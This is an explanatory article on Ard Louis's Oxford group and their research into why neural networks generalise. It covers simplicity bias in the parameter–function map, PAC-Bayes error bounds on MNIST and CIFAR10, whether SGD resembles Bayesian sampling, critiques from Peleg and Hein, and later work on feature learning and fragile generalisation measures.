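The formula works because a function with a high error rate is unlikely to fit many random examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs gets $m$ random examples right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. On average, then, the functions with at least that error rate that still fit the examples have a total prior probability of at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. If the total for all functions that fit the data, $P(U)$, is much larger than this, most of it must belong to functions with lower error rates. The two quantities are equal when $\epsilon$ is about $-\ln P(U)/m$, which is the main term in the formula and doesn't involve the number of parameters.

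Suppose there are 10,000 training images, each with one of two labels. If the prior were completely unbiased, the chance of getting every label right would be $2^{-10000}$. The bound on the error rate would then be at least 69%, which is useless because guessing gives 50%. If the chance were $e^{-1000}$, which is still tiny, the bound would be about 10%. So the bound can be useful even if random parameters are very unlikely to produce the right labels, as long as they do so vastly more often than coin tosses would.

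A probability like $e^{-1000}$ is too small to measure by drawing random parameters. The early version of the paper had estimated $P(U)$ for the seven-input network from the complexity of the functions it learned. For images, the researchers used a result that other groups had recently extended to deep networks. Under this result, the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random parameters follow a joint Gaussian distribution for any set of inputs, and researchers can calculate that distribution from the architecture. Turning the outputs into yes-or-no labels required a further approximation. The researchers checked the Gaussian description on ten images of handwritten digits by drawing random parameters for a real network ten million times, and the probabilities agreed extremely well. This was a very small test, but direct sampling is impossible for larger sets of images.

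They tested the bound on the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Each has ten classes, which they merged into two groups of five. They trained two kinds of network on 10,000 images from each collection. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image, while in fully connected networks each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer.

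| Images | Convolutional: measured error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: measured error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound was about six times the real error on MNIST and one and a half times on CIFAR10. It guarantees little for CIFAR10, where one of the two figures is above 50%. It is more useful for judging which tasks are hard, since it ranked the three datasets correctly for both networks.

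The researchers also repeated Zhang's experiment, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. The measured error rose, and the bound rose with it, because $P(U)$ fell by many orders of magnitude. This suggests an answer to Zhang's puzzle. A network can memorise random labels, but the functions that do so are far less probable under the prior than those that fit real labels, so the network is much more likely to find a function that generalises if one is available.

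In *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a stronger version of the bound, which holds with high probability for a single function and not only for the average over many. They tested it in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound followed the real error as they changed the images, the architecture and the amount of training data. It did not capture the effect of a network's width. It also could not capture the effect of the training method, because the formula does not include it.

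### Does training behave like random sampling?

In the slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, Louis (2025) separates two hypotheses in this early work. The first is that the parameter–function map strongly favours simple functions, and that this helps networks generalise. The second is that the map is the main reason trained networks end up with the functions they do, and that the training method makes only small corrections. Drawing parameters at random gives direct evidence for the bias in the first hypothesis, but not for the second hypothesis.

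McAllester's theorem covers a learner that draws parameters at random until they fit all the training data. Nobody trains networks like this, and for 10,000 MNIST digits it would take more than $e^{1000}$ attempts. To apply the theorem to real networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training samples nearly uniformly from the region of parameter space with zero training error. A function that occupies twice as much of that region would then be learned about twice as often.

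They had some indirect support for this assumption. The early version cited theoretical work that treats SGD as a random walk that eventually samples the possible parameters in the required way. Other groups had found that the Gaussian description generalises about as well as trained networks do. The bound's success also supports the assumption, but less strongly, because a loose bound can hold even if the assumption is fairly inaccurate.

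For a direct test, they went back to the seven-input network and trained it on 118 of the 128 inputs. This left the outputs for the other ten undetermined, so only 1,024 functions fit the training data, few enough for the same ones to recur over many runs. They trained the network with two methods, advSGD and a popular alternative called Adam, and counted how often each function came up. The frequencies agreed closely with the probabilities from the Gaussian calculation, with some scatter. They left out plain SGD because it did not reach zero training error on this task.

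The agreement also depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the random parameters. With a narrower spread, the match between training and random sampling became significantly worse. The bound was sensitive to the spread too. After SGD training, the variance of the networks' parameters was about a tenth of the value the researchers had assumed, and using the measured variance pushed the bound above 50%, even for correct labels. Valle-Pérez and colleagues warned that the measured variance isn't necessarily the right one to use, but they also saw a possible sign that SGD finds better solutions than random sampling would. They called their evidence promising but said the assumption that SGD behaves like random sampling needed the most further work. The group then studied it with larger networks and real images.

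## Tests, objections and later work on neural networks

Chris Mingard led much of the group's later work on neural networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), he recalls starting a machine-learning project with Louis in his second year as an undergraduate. Valle-Pérez introduced him to the subject. According to his CV, Mingard led two large papers as an undergraduate, then stayed at Oxford for a doctorate funded by IBM.

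The simplicity-bias bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it doesn't prove that a network favours any functions at all. The first paper, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019), proved that this bias exists in a simple perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

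Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and weights of sizes 3 and 1. The weights can have four combinations of signs, which make the perceptron answer 1 to three, two, one or none of the four possible input pairs. With more inputs, each combination of signs still gives a different number of 1s, so all these numbers are equally likely. For seven inputs, each number from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function never answers 1, so it has the whole 1/128. For functions that answer 1 exactly once, the 1/128 is divided among seven, and for those that answer 1 sixty-four times, it is divided among far more. So the functions that nearly always give the same answer, which the researchers call low-entropy, are individually the most likely on average. Adding layers strengthens this tendency.

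### Comparing training with random sampling

The second paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), returned to the question of whether SGD finds functions about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same real data, each from a different random start. They usually stopped training a copy as soon as it got every training label right. They then gave all the copies the same test set and treated each copy's list of answers as the function it had learned. Counting how often each list occurred gave $P_{\rm SGD}(f|S)$, the probability that training on the set $S$ ends in the function $f$.

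For random sampling, the corresponding probability comes from Bayes' rule. If $f$ fits the training data,

$$P_{\rm B}(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

and otherwise it is zero. Here $P(f)$ is the prior probability of $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, which the error bound called $P(U)$. Since $P(S)$ is the same for all of them, any preference among these functions comes from the prior. The researchers estimated the probabilities with the Gaussian calculation for infinitely wide networks.

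The two probabilities correlated strongly for several kinds of network and four popular variants of SGD, on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar data. $P_{\rm B}$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few functions at the top of the range, which had low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main reason networks generalise and that SGD makes smaller corrections. For example, changing the batch size (the number of examples SGD uses at each step) shifted the probabilities, but changing the step size could compensate.

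In some of the experiments, $P_{\rm B}$ was calculated only for functions that training had already found, so these experiments are less informative about functions that random sampling would favour but training would miss.

### An inbuilt Occam's razor

A match between training and the prior doesn't prove that the preference for simple functions is what makes networks generalise. Researchers had not been able to change that preference much, so some other property could have been responsible. Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis found a way to change it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. Rees, a master's student, worked on the experiments and theory with Mingard. Louis had already given a talk with the same title in February 2021.

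Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Networks need a strong version of it because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. There are $2^K$ descriptions of $K$ bits, so the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Only about one function in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than the maximum. A learner that picks at random among the functions that fit its data will therefore almost always pick a complex one.

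The prior offsets this growth if each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$. The total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ is then

$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times 2^{-K} = 1$$

up to a constant, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. The balance is delicate. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total would grow as $2^{0.1K}$, and functions 100 bits more complex would be about a thousand times as likely in total. The exponent itself depends on how one estimates complexity (the early fit to a similar network gave 0.38). The better evidence is that $P(K)$ came out nearly flat when the researchers measured it directly.

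To upset the balance, they used networks whose units apply the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the initial weights are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, small differences grow until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. The researchers moved between the regimes by changing $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random initial weights. Changing the spread has little effect on the bias in networks with the more common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

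They tried this on the seven-input problem with a ten-layer network. Even in the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. The researchers then trained the networks on 64 of the inputs, as in the earlier experiment, from 1,000 random starts.

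| | Ordered ($\sigma_w=1$) | Chaotic ($\sigma_w=8$) | Unbiased learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total prior probability by complexity | Nearly flat | Rises steeply with complexity | Rises steeply with complexity |
| Function most often learned | Usually simpler than the target | Usually more complex than the target | Almost always complex |
| Error on simple targets | Lowest | Significantly higher | About 50% |
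| Error on complex targets | High | High | About 50% |

In another experiment, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner's error rose steadily as they raised the limit. The ordered network's error barely changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network could learn more complex functions but hardly ever did. In 10,000 attempts on one target, the ordered network found no solutions with complexity much above 70, and the chaotic network found none much below 70.

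Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where SGD starts, so the chaotic network might have done badly because it was harder to train. To check whether the prior was enough to explain the results, the researchers predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using SGD. They multiplied the prior by $(1-\epsilon)^m$, the chance that a function with error rate $\epsilon$ fits $m$ random examples:

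$$P(K|S) \propto P(K)\,\bigl\langle(1-\epsilon)^m\bigr\rangle$$

where the brackets mean an average over the five most accurate functions of complexity $K$. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting them all. The more examples there are, the more the probability concentrates near the complexity of the target. The predictions followed the main trends for both the ordered and chaotic networks. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the prior caused the difference, although averaging over five functions is a rough shortcut.

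Results on real images were similar. Larger initial weights made networks worse at classifying MNIST and CIFAR10, and the difference shrank when the researchers made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST labels. For these datasets, they could measure the prior only roughly and couldn't repeat the full calculation.

The preference for simplicity makes networks worse at learning some functions. In his commentary for the University of Oxford, Louis pointed out that networks do no better than random guessing when their performance is averaged over all possible true-or-false functions.

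Mingard's thesis extends the idea using Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item is a tenth as common as the first. If there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, each with probability near $2^{-K}$, a function's probability is roughly proportional to one over its rank. Ranking the functions avoids having to choose a measure of complexity. Mingard reports that a wide range of networks follow this law. If the probabilities fall more slowly than Zipf's law, some error on new data is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, the network can't learn many of the more complex functions. Mingard listed Dingle, Louis's collaborator on RNA, as a co-author of a paper on this that was still unpublished in October 2025.

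### How much training adds

Many researchers think that SGD contributes more than the group's early papers suggested. The most direct challenge came from Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen, who objected that Mingard's estimates relied on infinitely wide networks and sampled finite ones instead. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), they drew random parameters for a small image network until it correctly labelled 16 handwritten digits, all 0s or 7s. They collected 2,000 such networks and compared them with 2,000 trained by SGD.

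An earlier study by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had found SGD and random sampling about equally good. Peleg and Hein reproduced this with the same initial weights, getting 83.6% accuracy on new digits for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. But those weights were unusually large. A network that fits its examples with large weights already gives very confident answers, so SGD gets almost no signal to improve them and nearly stops. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling stayed at about 83% because rescaling the weights of such a network doesn't change its answers.

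Random sampling gave an error of about 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which supports the group's view that the architecture matters. But SGD cut the error to under 4%, which is a serious problem for the claim that it makes only small corrections. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data, further training nearly always improved them.

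Part of the disagreement may come from how long the networks were trained. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped as soon as a network classified every training example correctly, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. The extra training moves the boundary between the two classes further from the examples. This difference doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because SGD still had some advantage over comparable random networks after a single pass.

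Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with random sampling, so they attributed the improvement to SGD. Adding layers worsened the results of random sampling and either worsened those of SGD or left them unchanged, an effect they attributed to the architecture. Random sampling becomes too slow with more than a few dozen images, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to larger training sets.

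The group has responded to this kind of objection mainly by limiting its claim. In the Occam's razor paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues separate two questions. The first is why networks with so many parameters generalise at all, and they think the prior largely answers it. The second is how to make a network that already generalises do better, and here they accept that SGD may add further useful preferences. They suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that training introduces. In an earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they wrote that their methods were "unlikely to solve" the second question. Louis also concedes in his commentary that simplicity is too broad to explain why some architectures outperform others on particular data. He suggests looking at symmetry. Convolutional networks suit images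 because they treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears.

This division is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the second question, including the difference between 83% and 96%, which is important to someone building a classifier.

The results also interested researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. If the architecture largely determines what a network learns, they should look there rather than at SGD for the source of unwanted behaviour. Some doubted that Kolmogorov complexity was the right measure. For example, a short program can copy a binary number, but an ordinary network trained to copy odd numbers won't reliably copy even ones. In *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant who appears to be Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is "not the best measure of complexity here".

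### Feature learning and fragile measures

The Gaussian calculation leaves out feature learning, in which a network changes how it represents its inputs internally as it trains. A network might come to represent a photograph by its edges, then by textures and finally by whole objects. The calculation assumes infinitely wide networks, in which these representations stay fixed. Mingard's thesis treats feature learning as the point where SGD stops resembling random sampling, and one section is titled "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Depends on the neural network".

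Two other members of the group, Yoonsoo Nam and Niclas Göring, have led much of the work on this. In 2024, Nam, Mingard, Louis and others developed a way to measure how a network's features change and how much of the target function they capture. Nam also led a paper on a solvable model of emergence, the sudden appearance of new abilities as networks grow or get more data.

Many theories of feature learning measure how much a network's internal representations change and treat a larger change as a sign of better learning. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), Göring, Louis and colleagues argue that the amount of change is a poor guide to whether the new features help on new data. To measure the benefit, they compare a network with an approximation whose features can't change. In one case, both improved at a similar rate until they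 had about 10,000 training examples. So a network can learn features without gaining much from them, at least until it has enough data. Louis's publication list for 2025 also includes a paper with Mingard and others on the biases of networks that learn true-or-false functions.

Researchers often try to predict how well a trained network will generalise to new data by calculating a number from its parameters. In *Position* (2025), Shuofeng Zhang and Louis, both at the Rudolf Peierls Centre, argue that many of these measures are fragile, because small changes in training can alter them drastically while the network's performance stays about the same.

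Their main example is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through a network. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on pictures of clothing. With SGD and a small training set, the path norm was about 100,000. When they switched to the optimiser Adam with the same step size, it fell to about 0.1, and reducing Adam's step size tenfold raised it above 100,000 again. The error on new images hardly changed. Another popular measure was steadier but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, although CIFAR10 is much harder.

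The error bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020 did best, again following the real error across datasets and training-set sizes. But because it ignores the training method, it automatically passes the test of changing the optimiser. Zhang and Louis acknowledge the objection that the bound may be stable only because it leaves out things that matter in practice, including feature learning. They call it a tool for calibration and recommend that anyone proposing a new measure test it against changes in training, harder data and continued training after the network has fitted its examples. The case against the other measures doesn't depend on this bound, since the path norm's large swings are a problem regardless.

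Louis's publication list dates the position paper to 2026. Another 2026 paper, with Ouns El Harzli, Nam and others, gives conditions under which deep ReLU networks are stable, meaning that small changes in the training data don't greatly change what they learn. Louis has also continued his work on evolution, with a 2026 paper on how genotype–phenotype maps affect the paths open to natural selection. Other groups are studying the link between learning and compression. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this link in networks whose parameters can each take only two values.

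### Public comments on AI

Louis's public comments on AI are mostly about how it works. In a March 2020 introduction to deep learning for physicists on the University of Oxford's podcast site, he asked whether the hype was justified or the field was about to reach fundamental limits. In the 2025 commentary, he wrote that the success of networks in science suggests that their preference for simplicity reflects something deep about nature. His example was a network that greatly sped up simulations of flowing fluids, although its training data did not force it to obey the equations of flow.

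The commentary also gives a practical reason to understand neural networks, which people often call black boxes. Louis warned that not knowing how they reach their conclusions makes it hard to explain or challenge AI systems' decisions. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it.
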